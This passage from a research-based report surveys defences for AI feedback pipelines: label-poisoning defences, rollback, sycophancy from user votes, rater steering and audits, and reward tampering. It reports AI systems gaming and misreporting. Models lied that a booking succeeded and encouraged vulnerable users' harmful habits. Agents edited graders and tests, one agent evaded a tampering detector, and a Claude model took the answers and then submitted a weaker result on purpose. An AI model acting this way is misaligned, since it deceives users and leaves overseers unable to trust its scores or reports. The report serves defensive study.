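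In the example this gives $0.48+0.10=0.58$, well above the true worst case of 0.26 and even above the 0.40 that an attacker could achieve against ordinary DPO. The formula never gives less than the limit for an undefended method, because without any defence $K$ reversals can shift the average gradient by at most the sum of the top $K$ scores divided by $N$, and the first term already includes that amount. The formula therefore limits how badly Trim-K can go wrong, but it can't be used to show that trimming is better than doing nothing. Yang and colleagues note that their guarantees don't rank the methods, so the case for trimming depends on experiments.

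The guarantee for the trained parameters is weaker still when the loss is nearly flat, because a small error in the gradient can then move the parameters a long way. The researchers therefore also tested versions with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty limits the attacker's influence but also reduces how much the model learns from honest labels.

### How the methods compare

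In the main experiment, the researchers used 160,000 preference pairs from Reddit and reversed 30% of the labels, which they describe as a severe stress test. The model was small, with 384 weights applied to features from a fixed language model. They measured how far its choices among 100 candidate responses differed from those of a model trained with DPO on clean labels, with zero meaning no difference.

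| Method | Main assumption | Random reversals | Reversals of highest-scoring pairs | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Accurate labels | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | A sound starting model | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | A limit on the number of reversals | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | A limit on the number of reversals | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Trim-K with penalty | Both of the above | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
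| rDPO | Independent errors at a known rate | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | False labels are hard to fit | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | Later preferences resemble the data | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

rDPO did clearly best against random errors but worst against the targeted attack, which chose reversals to push the model towards a particular goal. Under that attack, it ended up almost four times as far from the clean model as DPO with no defence. Its formula probably explains why. With $\epsilon=0.3$, an undecided model learns 2.5 times as much from every label as it would under DPO, to make up for random errors, which cancel one another. Reversals that all push the same way don't cancel, so the correction amplifies them.

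Trim-K nearly eliminated the damage when the attacker reversed the highest-scoring pairs, because it removed exactly those pairs. The targeted attacker considered the direction of each shift as well as its size, and Trim-K removed only 42% of the reversed labels. It also discarded many useful labels and did worse than ordinary DPO against this attack.

Adding the penalty reversed that result, but most of the improvement came from the penalty itself. The penalty alone reduced the difference from 0.289 to 0.130, and trimming reduced it further to 0.118. WDPO did slightly better at 0.103, although it was not designed for this attack. It also differed from the clean model by 0.096 when there was no attack. In this setting WDPO adds a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so it may resist poison largely by learning less from any label.

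These defences can do harm when the attack is smaller. Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack on 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets. With 20% or 30% of labels reversed, the penalised versions of their methods produced models closer to the clean model than DPO did. With 5% reversed, they produced models further from it on all three datasets. On the Reddit data, the difference from the clean model was 0.030 with the defence and 0.015 without it. Attackers of real systems are more likely to control 5% of the labels than 30%, so a developer who used these defences routinely could end up with a model further from the clean one than if they had used DPO.

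However, that comparison averages over ordinary prompts, so a backdoor or a single false fact would barely affect it. A defence that slightly reduces general performance might still be worthwhile if it prevented one dangerous behaviour, but the experiments don't show whether it would.

The developer also has to guess $K$. When the true share of reversed labels was 20%, the penalised versions beat ordinary DPO at every guess from 0% to 32%. Without the penalty, a higher guess usually worsened the results. The researchers could pick the best value by comparing the results with a model trained on clean data, which a developer under attack wouldn't have.

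Large language models don't have fixed features, so the shift a reversed label causes changes as they learn. In a preliminary test on a tiny neural network with 30% of labels reversed, Trim-K with the penalty reduced the difference from 0.213 to 0.115, and recalculating the scores during training reduced it to 0.106. Nobody has yet extended the guarantee to such models. The guarantee also covers only reversed labels, so it doesn't apply to BadReward, whose labels are correct, or to false votes on single responses, which don't come in pairs.

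### Undoing the effects of a bad source

Suppose developers learn that a contractor has been selling invented labels for two weeks. They can find those labels without a detector because the provenance records name the contractor on each one. They can then quarantine the labels, keeping them in storage but barring every training job from using them. Quarantine is better than deletion because the labels are evidence and the suspicion may be wrong.

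The developers must also trace what the labels influenced. A reward model may have been trained on them and then used to select responses for the chat model's training set. If the labels served as examples for a language model that then labelled more pairs, as in the work on Skywork-Reward-V2, those pairs should be quarantined too. Signed records of each processing step let the developers look up where the labels were used.

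If the evidence against a source is weaker, developers can train two small reward models, one with the source's labels and one without, and compare them on the subjects the source covered. Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a single label. Removing a whole source may reveal a bias that is too weak to see in any single label, but it won't reveal a secret trigger phrase that the developers never test.

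Developers can also routinely quarantine new feedback for a few days before training on it. This gives them time to notice a burst of votes on an obscure subject or to hear that someone has stolen an account. However, the model then learns more slowly from its users, and a cycle as fast as Cursor's would not allow the delay.

A staged release limits the harm from poisoned feedback that other defenses miss. The developer first gives the new model to perhaps 1% of users and compares its answers with the old model's on the subjects that recent feedback covered. This comparison can catch a new bias toward one company's products, but it won't catch a backdoor unless someone happens to use the trigger. Even then, the staged release reduces the number of people exposed and keeps most of the next round of feedback from being based on a poisoned model's responses.

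Rollback means restoring a version of the model saved before the poisoned feedback entered training. Suppose a company updates its model every day and saves each version, and the contractor's first invented labels entered training on day 10. If the company finds out on day 24, it can restore the day 9 version at once, then retrain it on the feedback from days 10 to 24 without the contractor's labels.

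The remaining feedback from day 10 onwards also needs care, because users were rating responses from a poisoned model. Even if their votes are honest, a thumbs-up on a response that shows the poisoned behavior would teach that behavior again. If each record includes the version of the model that wrote the response, the developers can find these votes and check or exclude them.

Training the current model further on clean feedback would be cheaper, but experiments by Sanderson and colleagues showed that this may deactivate a backdoor without removing it. Duan and colleagues point out that methods for erasing a particular concept from a model require the developer to identify the malicious concept or trigger, and may reduce the quality of the model's output. For a rollback, the developer needs to know only where the bad feedback came from and when it first entered training.

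These methods all depend on fields that pipelines often drop, such as the account, the time and the model version. The examples that trained Meta's Love-reaction reward model lacked all three, so nobody could tell from the examples alone which ones to quarantine or how far back to go.

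## Can honest feedback from known sources still mislead training?

OpenAI rolled back a model in April 2025, though no one has reported any forged votes or altered records. The votes came from real users who meant them, so signatures and identity checks would not have helped.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also fuelled users' anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

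User votes were part of the cause. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and the update added a new one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The company believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial when tested alone, together weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. A few days earlier, in a shorter account called *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had admitted that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) put more of the blame on votes, reporting in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that staff traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

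OpenAI's checks missed the problem partly because one of them relied on the same kind of evidence as the training. In an A/B test, a company gives a new version to some users and compares their reactions with those of users who still have the old one. In OpenAI's test, the new version did well on votes, side-by-side preferences and usage. But a model trained to win votes will tend to do well in a test that counts votes, even if it has other faults. Results on fixed sets of questions also looked good, but none of these tests measured sycophancy before release. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users liked it.

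The company has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that bad behaviour can block a release even when user metrics are good. For GPT-5, it also scored responses for sycophancy and used the scores in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the sycophancy score on a fixed set of conversations fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early tests with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. These figures may overstate the improvement if the same scorer graded both the training and the tests.

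The rollback only partly fixed the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

### Why sincere ratings reward flattery

People may honestly prefer advice that is bad for them or for others. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested this in two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people read an AI's response to an imaginary quarrel in which most readers had judged the user to be wrong. In the other, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly gave each participant either a sycophantic AI or a non-sycophantic one.

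In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality and trusted the AI more. In the live conversations, those who talked with the sycophantic chatbot also judged themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the conflict. Participants honestly rated how good the advice seemed to them, but the other person in the conflict did not rate it.

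In its first account, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This may not help if it measures satisfaction by whether people come back. Cheng and colleagues found that participants were more willing to return to the sycophantic AI, and employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the April update had made test users more likely to return daily.

Training can turn a slight preference for flattery into a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how. In the penalised training problem described earlier, the best solution multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a share $p$ of the model's original responses agree with a user's false belief, and each of these scores $d$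 points more than a response that corrects the user. After training, the share becomes

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{d/\beta}}{p\,e^{d/\beta}+1-p}$$

If raters prefer the agreeing response 55% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model gives a reward difference of $d=\ln(55/45)$, or about 0.2 points. If 30% of the model's responses agree before training ($p=30\%$), that share rises to 76% with $\beta=0.1$, but only to 34% with a much stronger penalty of $\beta=1$. A model that almost never agreed with false beliefs before training would barely change in either case.

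Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for pipelines that generate several responses and keep the one with the highest score, as Meta's does. In their experiments, reward models often favoured agreement, and this predicted which way the trained model's behaviour would shift. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of agreeing responses, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its original level. But developers would first have to identify the prompts in which the user is wrong, which they can't do from users' votes.

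### Choosing who rates what

A developer can also bias a model by choosing which honest people to ask. In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) studied what a dishonest collector, the person or program that assigns raters to items, could do. In their set-up, the collector can't alter ratings or the training method. Each person judges a fixed number of items and each item gets a fixed number of ratings, in some tests from fixed demographic groups. The collector can consult people's past judgments but must assign raters before anyone judges the new items.

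Their example has two raters, Alice and Bob, who can each judge one chatbot response. Alice is more likely than Bob to call a response about health unsafe, while Bob is more likely to do so for a response about politics. If Alice judges politics and Bob judges health, swapping their tasks makes both responses more likely to be rated unsafe, even though each rater still judges one response and answers honestly.

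The swap works because Alice's and Bob's strictness depends on the subject. If Alice were stricter than Bob by the same amount on every subject, swapping them would make an unsafe rating more likely on one response and less likely on the other, and the expected number of unsafe ratings would stay the same.

The researchers tested this with existing ratings, revealing only those their assignments selected. One dataset held judgments of whether a chatbot's responses were safe. In the smaller tests, 104 people each rated three of 104 items, and the collector knew 100 past judgments from each person. They trained a language model with 2 billion parameters to predict the ratings, then counted how many new items it flagged as unsafe. They compared the results with the average for six random assignments that ignored past judgments.

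| Test | Ratings per person | Change in items flagged as unsafe (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller dataset, first split | 3 | +63.1 | 48.5 to 76.7 |
| Smaller dataset, second split | 3 | +5.0 | 0.1 to 12.7 |
| Larger dataset | 3 | +8.9 | 5.0 to 13.1 |
| Larger dataset, more ratings | 9 | +6.1 | −2.6 to 14.1 |

The first two tests used the same people and the same number of ratings, and differed only in how the researchers divided the items. The results may have varied so widely because the model flags an item only when its score crosses a threshold, so a similar shift in scores can move many items across it or almost none. Another language model, with 7 billion parameters, showed the same contrast, with increases of 37 points in the first split and 2 in the second.

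Who rates which items can also affect the model, even when nobody is trying to influence it. In the last test, models trained on different random assignments disagreed on 13% of items on average. An earlier comparison with only two random assignments had put the effect of steering at −5.5 points instead of +6.1. The last test is therefore weak evidence that the collector can steer the model.

The evidence is more consistent in a second dataset, in which 48 people had rated how hazardous short video clips looked. Liu and colleagues selected 18 ratings from each person and three for each training video. On a 100-point scale, steering upwards raised the trained model's average rating by 3.6 points, and steering downwards lowered it by 3.5. With six ratings per video, the average rose by 3.9 points or fell by 2.5.

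They then checked whether differences between subjects explained the result. They kept the amounts by which each person's past ratings had differed from the predicted ones, but shuffled those amounts among the videos. The 7-point gap between the models steered up and down disappeared.

In these simulations, the collector knew far more about each person's past ratings than most schedulers probably would. But many pipelines have good reason to keep such histories, because they help identify careless raters. In the first split of the safety data, linking 100 past judgments to each person instead of 10 raised the share of flagged items by 49 points. It would therefore be sensible to withhold the histories from whoever assigns the work.

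Fixing half of the assignments by a public rule that ignores past judgments also helped. The collector made the remaining assignments, so the number of ratings stayed the same. On the videos, the gap between the models steered up and those steered down fell from 7.0 to 2.8 points for one type of image model and from 9.0 to 3.5 for another. Assigning everyone at random would leave the collector no choice, but it would stop an honest collector from matching people to subjects they understand.

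Other remedies gave mixed results. One required each person to judge a set number of items from each group of similar items. On the videos, this reduced the gap to 5.0 points, compared with 6.5 when the groups were arbitrary, but it did not reliably reduce the gap on the safety data. Adjusting the finished model's scores against separate ratings removed some effects and left others.

In the worst case, the choice of who compares which responses can reverse a majority, even if everyone answers truthfully. Liu and colleagues prove that this can happen in a group of 27 people comparing three responses, A, B and C, where 15 people prefer A to B, 15 prefer B to C and 15 prefer A to C. Each person compares only one pair, and each pair gets nine ratings. A collector who knows everyone's preferences can assign the pairs so that every comparison comes out 6 to 3 against the group's majority.

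An append-only log of these ratings would look normal. The steering would be visible only if the records also included the assignment rule and what the collector knew when applying it.

### Raters who are reliable on some subjects

Methods that give each rater a single reliability score, such as Dawid and Skene's, also work less well when a rater's accuracy varies by topic. A rater might be right on 95% of 900 ordinary items but on only 20% of 100 items about her employer's products, which she may sincerely believe are excellent. Overall she is right 87.5% of the time, so the formula given earlier assigns her a weight of 1.9. On items about the products, the correct weight would be −1.4, because her choice there is evidence for the opposite answer.

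Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) call this the "Jekyll & Hyde" problem in *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*. They claim to prove that if honest raters are a minority on a disputed subject, no method can recover the truth from ratings alone. Their proof compares two possible situations, one where response A is better and one where response B is better. The honest raters report the truth in both. If the ratings followed the same pattern in both, no calculation could tell the two situations apart.

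The proof as printed does not establish this, because the biased raters favour B in both situations. Suppose two raters are honest and eight are biased. If A is better, two raters favour A and eight favour B. If B is better, all ten favour B. Random errors could hide the difference in a few ratings but not in a large number, so a developer who knew how the biased raters behave could tell which response was better.

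A later step in the proof contradicts the earlier step by assuming the biased raters switch sides whenever the truth changes. Even under that assumption, the two situations would look different, because eight raters would favour B in one and A in the other.

The conclusion is still correct, however, and a different example proves it. Suppose four raters say A is better, four say B is better, and two abstain.

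| Raters | If A is better | If B is better |
|---|---|---|
| Four who choose A | Honest | Biased |
| Four who choose B | Biased | Honest |
| Two who abstain | Uninformative | Uninformative |

The ratings are identical whether A or B is better, so a rule that uses them to choose either one will be wrong in one of the two situations. Tossing a coin is wrong half the time. Knowing that exactly four raters are honest does not help, and neither do more ratings if the two camps keep disagreeing in the same way.

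Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) made an earlier, general version of this argument in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*. If fewer than half of the raters are reliable, dishonest raters can imitate the pattern of the reliable ones' ratings but apply it to different items. The developer can then tell which group is reliable only by using ratings from someone they already trust. A biased majority may still be detected, but no method based on ratings alone can detect every one.

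### What audits can settle

An audit checks an item against a trusted answer obtained outside the ordinary feedback. In the example with two camps of four, one correct audit is enough to identify the honest camp.

Larger problems may also need few audits. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, showed that even when most of the data is false, an algorithm can often produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is accurate. The number of verified data points needed to choose from the list grows roughly with the logarithm of its length, so doubling the list adds only a fixed number of checks.

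Steinhardt and colleagues applied a similar idea to raters. Reliable raters should rank items roughly the same way, so they form a large group. If at least 40% of raters are reliable, there can be at most two separate groups of that size. The manager can then rate a few items herself and see which group agrees with her. The number of items she must rate does not grow with the number of raters or items.

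The guarantee requires far more ratings from each ordinary rater than from the manager. Suppose 40% of the raters are reliable, half of the items are good, and the manager will accept an average error of 0.1 on a quality scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out unknown constant factors, the formulas require several hundred ratings from the manager but more than 300,000 from each rater. The researchers think the number required from each rater can probably be reduced. For now, their theorem is more useful as evidence that a few audits can be enough in principle than as a practical plan for a company.

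Ghasemi and Crowley designed an algorithm, CESA-LinUCB, for raters whose reliability depends on the subject. It predicts how reliable each rater is in the current context and weights their ratings accordingly. It updates these predictions only when it receives an audit, so a biased majority can't gain weight by agreeing with one another.

CESA-LinUCB was tested in an artificial environment with ten raters. Two were honest, three were truthful in half of the contexts and reversed their scores in the other half, and five gave nearly full marks to everything. CESA-LinUCB soon made few further mistakes, while a standard algorithm kept making them. Replacing the average rating with the median, a common defence against extreme values, made the standard algorithm worse. Because five of the ten raters gave nearly full marks, the median was too high to help much in identifying the best choice.

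Auditing about 5% of rounds was enough in this test, and less than about 1% was too little. These percentages may not carry over to other pipelines, because in the researchers' theoretical guarantee, the average loss per round from trusting the wrong raters depends on the total number of audits. A pipeline with far more feedback might therefore need to audit a smaller share of it.

The test was also artificial in important ways. The biased raters never changed their behaviour, and even without audits, a developer could have spotted the five who approved of everything. In a real pipeline, audits of good responses would not expose such raters, because their approval would be correct each time, so audits should include bad responses too.

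Which subjects developers audit matters as much as how many audits they do. If a disputed subject makes up 1% of the feedback and developers audit a random 5% of all items, only one item in 2,000 will be both on that subject and audited. Developers can save effort by concentrating on subjects where raters split into opposing groups. But they also need to audit some subjects where raters agree, because a bias that most people share, such as a liking for flattery, may cause no disagreement.

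### Reversing a rater's labels

A rater who is consistently wrong can be useful if the developer knows it, since reversing her labels makes them mostly right. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, developed a method called TriTrust that learns when to do this. It adds a trust value $a_k$ for each rater $k$ to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P_k(y_1 \succ y_2)=\sigma\big(a_k\,[r(y_1)-r(y_2)]\big)$$

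If $a_k$ is positive, the rater tends to prefer the better option, and the method learns from her labels as usual. If it is near zero, her labels have little effect. If it is negative, she tends to prefer the worse option, so her vote for one option raises the score of the other.

The method learns the scores and trust values together, so it has the same ambiguity as Dawid and Skene's. It fits the ratings just as well if every score difference and every trust value changes sign. TriTrust starts with equal scores for all options and equal trust in all raters, so its first update follows the larger group of raters.

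This works if the reliable raters outnumber those who consistently prefer the worse option. With three reliable raters and one adversarial one, TriTrust recovered the right ranking in all 200 simulated runs. With one reliable rater and three adversarial ones, it failed in all 200, because it treated the adversaries as reliable and reversed the honest rater's labels, which then supported the attack.

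Hosseini and colleagues also used the method to train simulated robots. In a sweeping task with one adversary among four raters, the robot trained with TriTrust succeeded about 85% of the time, while a robot trained by a method that trusted all four equally almost never succeeded. These raters were programs with fixed habits, and the researchers did not test language models or human raters.

TriTrust gives each rater only one trust value, so it can't correct for a rater who is biased only about her employer's products. Her good labels on other subjects would give her a positive value, and her labels on those products would still mistrain the model. When a rater reversed their choices only some of the time, TriTrust reduced that rater's influence instead of learning when to reverse the labels.

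The researchers also warn that reversing labels makes sense only when raters share an underlying goal. They write that when people have different values, "inverting a dissenting source could override valid preferences". Suppose three raters want a chatbot to joke about religion and a fourth consistently objects. Reversing her labels would count each objection as support for the jokes, which is worse than ignoring her. An audit can't settle the disagreement, because there is no correct answer to check her against. The developers have to decide whose preferences the model should follow.

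## How can a model be kept from influencing its own feedback?

Developers can stop a model from changing its scores by running the grader where the model can't write to it. Keeping a model from swaying human raters is harder, because they have to read what it writes. A model can also learn to produce what its grader scores highly instead of what the developers want. Isolating the grader doesn't prevent this, because the model can do it without tampering with the grader.

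A coding model that is rewarded when its program passes a set of tests can get a good score for a broken program in several ways. It might edit the tests so that any program passes, tell the user that the program works and collect a thumbs-up before she has tried it, or write a program that handles only the inputs the tests usually contain. In each case, a signature added when the score is logged will be valid. This can happen without the model planning to cheat, because training makes any behavior that scored well more likely, even if the model first did it by accident.

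### True and observed reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, described such failures mathematically. Their agent moves between states, which are the situations it can be in. Each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, which measures what the designers want. The agent sees only the observed reward:

$$\hat R(s)=C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

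The corruption function $C_s$ maps the true reward in state $s$ to the reward the agent observes. In an uncorrupted state, the two are the same. In one of the researchers' examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The sensor then always reads 1, so $C_s$ maps every true reward in that state to 1.

Everitt and colleagues proved that if any kind of corruption is possible, no way of behaving is safe. For every world, they construct a mirrored one with true reward $\dot R^-(s)=1-\dot R(s)$ and corruption function $C^-_s(x)=C_s(1-x)$. The agent observes the same rewards in both:

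$$C^-_s\big(\dot R^-(s)\big)=C_s\big(1-(1-\dot R(s))\big)=C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

The robot can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both. But its true rewards in the two add up to 1 at every step, so the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other. Suppose the robot can stand in the shower or work in the kitchen.

| Place | Observed reward | True reward if the shower is corrupt | True reward in the mirrored world |
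|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A robot that stays in the kitchen makes the best choice in the first world but gets 0.8 points per step less than it could in the mirrored one. The reverse is true of a robot that stays in the shower. A robot that splits its time equally gets 0.4 points per step less than it could in either world, and no other policy has a smaller worst-case loss. By the general theorem, every policy's worst-case loss is likewise at least half that of the worst possible policy.

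The proof assumes the mirrored world is possible, so a designer who can rule out some kinds of corruption may do better. But a limit on the number of corrupt states isn't enough. Everitt and colleagues constructed cases with at most two corrupt states in which even an agent that tries to correct for corruption does almost as badly as possible. With ten risky states, it eventually misses 0.9 of a possible 1 point per step. This happens because the agent learns about each state only while it is there, so it can't check a corrupt state's high reward against information from other states.

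### Reports from several places

Decoupled feedback lets the agent learn about one state while it is in another. The robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. If the short circuit affects only reports the robot receives in the shower, the report it receives in the kitchen will be correct.

If at most $q$ of the reporting states are corrupt and every sound state reports the true reward, then $2q+1$ reports from different states are enough to establish the reward of any state. At most $q$ of them are wrong, so at least $q+1$ are right and form a majority. With only $2q$ reports, the vote could be a tie. One report from a state known to be sound is also enough, and an audit can provide it.

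For a coding model, the reporting states could be separate machines that run the tests. Suppose at most one of three machines is corrupt. The model has tampered with machine A, which sends the result "pass" three times, while machines B and C each send "fail" once. The false result wins three to two if every report is counted, but the correct result wins two to one if each machine is counted once. Machine A's reports don't count separately because the same fault produced all three.

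The theorem doesn't cover errors in the question itself. If all three machines run the same badly written test, they will report the same wrong result, and the assumption that at most one is corrupt will be false. Everitt and colleagues say that handling systematic misjudgments by a human supervisor probably requires different assumptions. Experiments are needed to measure how often graders share errors.

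### Scoring an action the model didn't take

Collecting several reports about every action would be expensive. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, proposed a method that needs only one score per step. It works as follows:

1. The model independently draws two actions from its current policy, one to carry out and one to ask about.
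2. It carries out the first action. If this tampers with the feedback, it changes the score that the system is about to record.
3. A supervisor scores only the action that the model asked about.
4. Training makes that action more or less likely, depending on the recorded score.

Suppose the model can either work, which deserves a score of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next score. At first it chooses each option half the time.

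| Method | Average recorded score for working | Average recorded score for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Score the action carried out | 1 | 10 |
| Score a separately drawn action | 6 | 5 |
| Same, but tampering raises only scores for tampering | 1 | 5 |

Ordinary training heavily rewards tampering. With decoupled approval, half of all scores are 10 points too high, but this raises the average scores for both working and tampering by 5 points, so working still averages one point more than tampering, as it should.

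The same cancellation holds for any number of actions. Let $k$ be the action the model asks about, $\pi(k)$ its probability, $\delta(k)$ the supervisor's true score and $c$ the amount that tampering adds. The average training update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k)\big]$$

The second term splits into two factors because $c$ depends on the action carried out, and the model drew $k$ independently of that action. The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1, so only the update based on the true scores remains.

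Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a three-dimensional simulation in which an agent collects apples. The simulation stored the score as the distance between two blocks that the agent could push.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
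| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Scores that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupled approval reduced tampering to the rate of an agent that had nothing to gain from it, but most of the improvement came from approval without decoupling. An agent trained on approval considers only the score for its next action, so it tampers with blocks in its path but doesn't detour to reach them. In a second version of the algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. The supervisor in these tests was a program trained on the true rewards, so the results don't show how well people could judge actions they never saw carried out.

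The tampering detector caught every episode in which an agent it had not seen before tampered. But another agent, trained against the detector, learned to move both blocks a little at a time and tampered without triggering it in 46% of episodes.

Decoupled approval can fail when tampering raises only the scores for tampering. The errors then no longer cancel, and tampering averages 5 while working averages 1, as the last row of the table of averages shows. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandising, and suspect that the method can still succeed if the model seldom chooses them. In the example, if the model tampers with probability $p$, the average score for tampering is $10p$, so working scores higher as long as $p$ is below 10%.

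The gap matters for chatbots because the text a rater judges can distort her judgment. Drawing a second response independently doesn't protect her from a persuasive falsehood in the one she reads. Decoupling therefore works better against damage outside the response, such as an altered score file, than against persuasion.

### Winning votes by manipulation

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from simulated users. In one setting, the model had to book a ticket, but its booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when the model admitted the error. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

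In another setting, users described harmful habits to a chatbot that acted as a therapist. The researchers made only 2% of the users vulnerable, and these users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their habits. The chatbot learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encouraged their habits, while giving the other users appropriate advice. It scored about the same on standard tests for flattery and toxic language as it had before training. The effect resembles a backdoor, with a type of user as the trigger, though no attacker planted it.

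Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the manipulation by mixing in examples of safe behaviour. This had little effect even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, though it made the model look safer on the standard tests. They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations in which the chatbot behaved harmfully. That often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about the ticket and began talking users out of the trip instead, because the filter had left that behaviour in the training data, where it still earned votes.

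The experiments show that a small minority of users casting such votes can be enough. Language models played all the users, though, so the experiments can't show how many real people would vote this way.

One remedy is to limit what the model knows about whoever will judge it. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about the individual paid raters who will judge its answers, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. A developer could do something similar with user feedback by leaving the user's profile out of the model's prompt in a sample of conversations and having someone other than the user rate them. But the profile often makes the answers more useful, and the outside rater may not know whether, for example, a ticket mentioned in the conversation exists.

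### Keeping the grader out of reach

Models have tampered with automatic graders outside simulations. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reviews several cases from leading developers. When METR, which tests advanced models, tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it found the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model it had tested with the same software. A check for implausibly good results would miss some cheating. According to Anthropic, a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers to a task, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

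The most direct protection is to run the grader outside the model's workspace. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) asked AI agents to improve small machine-learning systems and placed the scoring program among files the agents could edit. The agents edited it in half of the episodes, although nobody had told them to. These edits had no effect on the score when the researchers computed it with a clean copy of the program kept elsewhere. The protection increased the typical running time by 25% to 31%, but by only about 2% for a control agent that changed no files.

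The models were small and weak by current standards, and their rate of editing the scoring program may be a poor guide to that of other models. The rate was 0.5 for both language models, but the researchers tested each with two kinds of agent, and one kind may have edited the program every time while the other never did. The evidence that the protection works is stronger, because it also stopped a scripted attacker that altered the score in all 120 episodes without the protection.

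A model that has seen the test answers can get a false score even if no one has tampered with the grader. With the scoring program protected, the same attacker could still train on the answers it was supposed to predict, and it succeeded every time until the researchers also blocked access to the test data.

Developers can also let a model read the tests but not change them. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured the effect using programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 54% of one set. Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them but left other ways to cheat. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero, but models then did worse on ordinary tasks, probably because programmers normally use test results to find their mistakes.

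A compromise is to show the model some tests and hold back the rest. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) did this with three commercial coding agents and 145 clearly specified problems. No program that simply stored the expected answers passed all the held-out tests, but three that relied on unsound shortcuts did, because the tests happened not to cover the cases where the shortcuts failed. Nine programs passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test, and the researchers judged four of them to be honest attempts. Because honest attempts can also fail held-out tests, *Countdown-Code* (2026) doesn't treat such a failure as proof of cheating.

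Held-out tests are therefore better for withholding an undeserved reward than for concluding that a model cheated, because a program that fails one is wrong even if the model didn't cheat. Developers should also keep some tests out of training, since passing a test that affects the reward is weaker evidence that the model can solve new problems.

Gabor and colleagues got better results by having another language model read the solutions. GPT-5 raised one false alarm on the clearly specified problems and missed none of the known cases. But the whole study had only 12 known cases, and people didn't check every solution that all the detectors had passed. A language model that shares the coding model's weaknesses could also miss the same faults.

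Bad tests can encourage cheating. On nine problems where the tests rejected some valid answers, OpenAI's Codex stored expected answers in its program four times, compared with once on the 145 clear problems. Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% by letting it stop and report that a task was faulty. This helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1, so it can't replace a protected grader.

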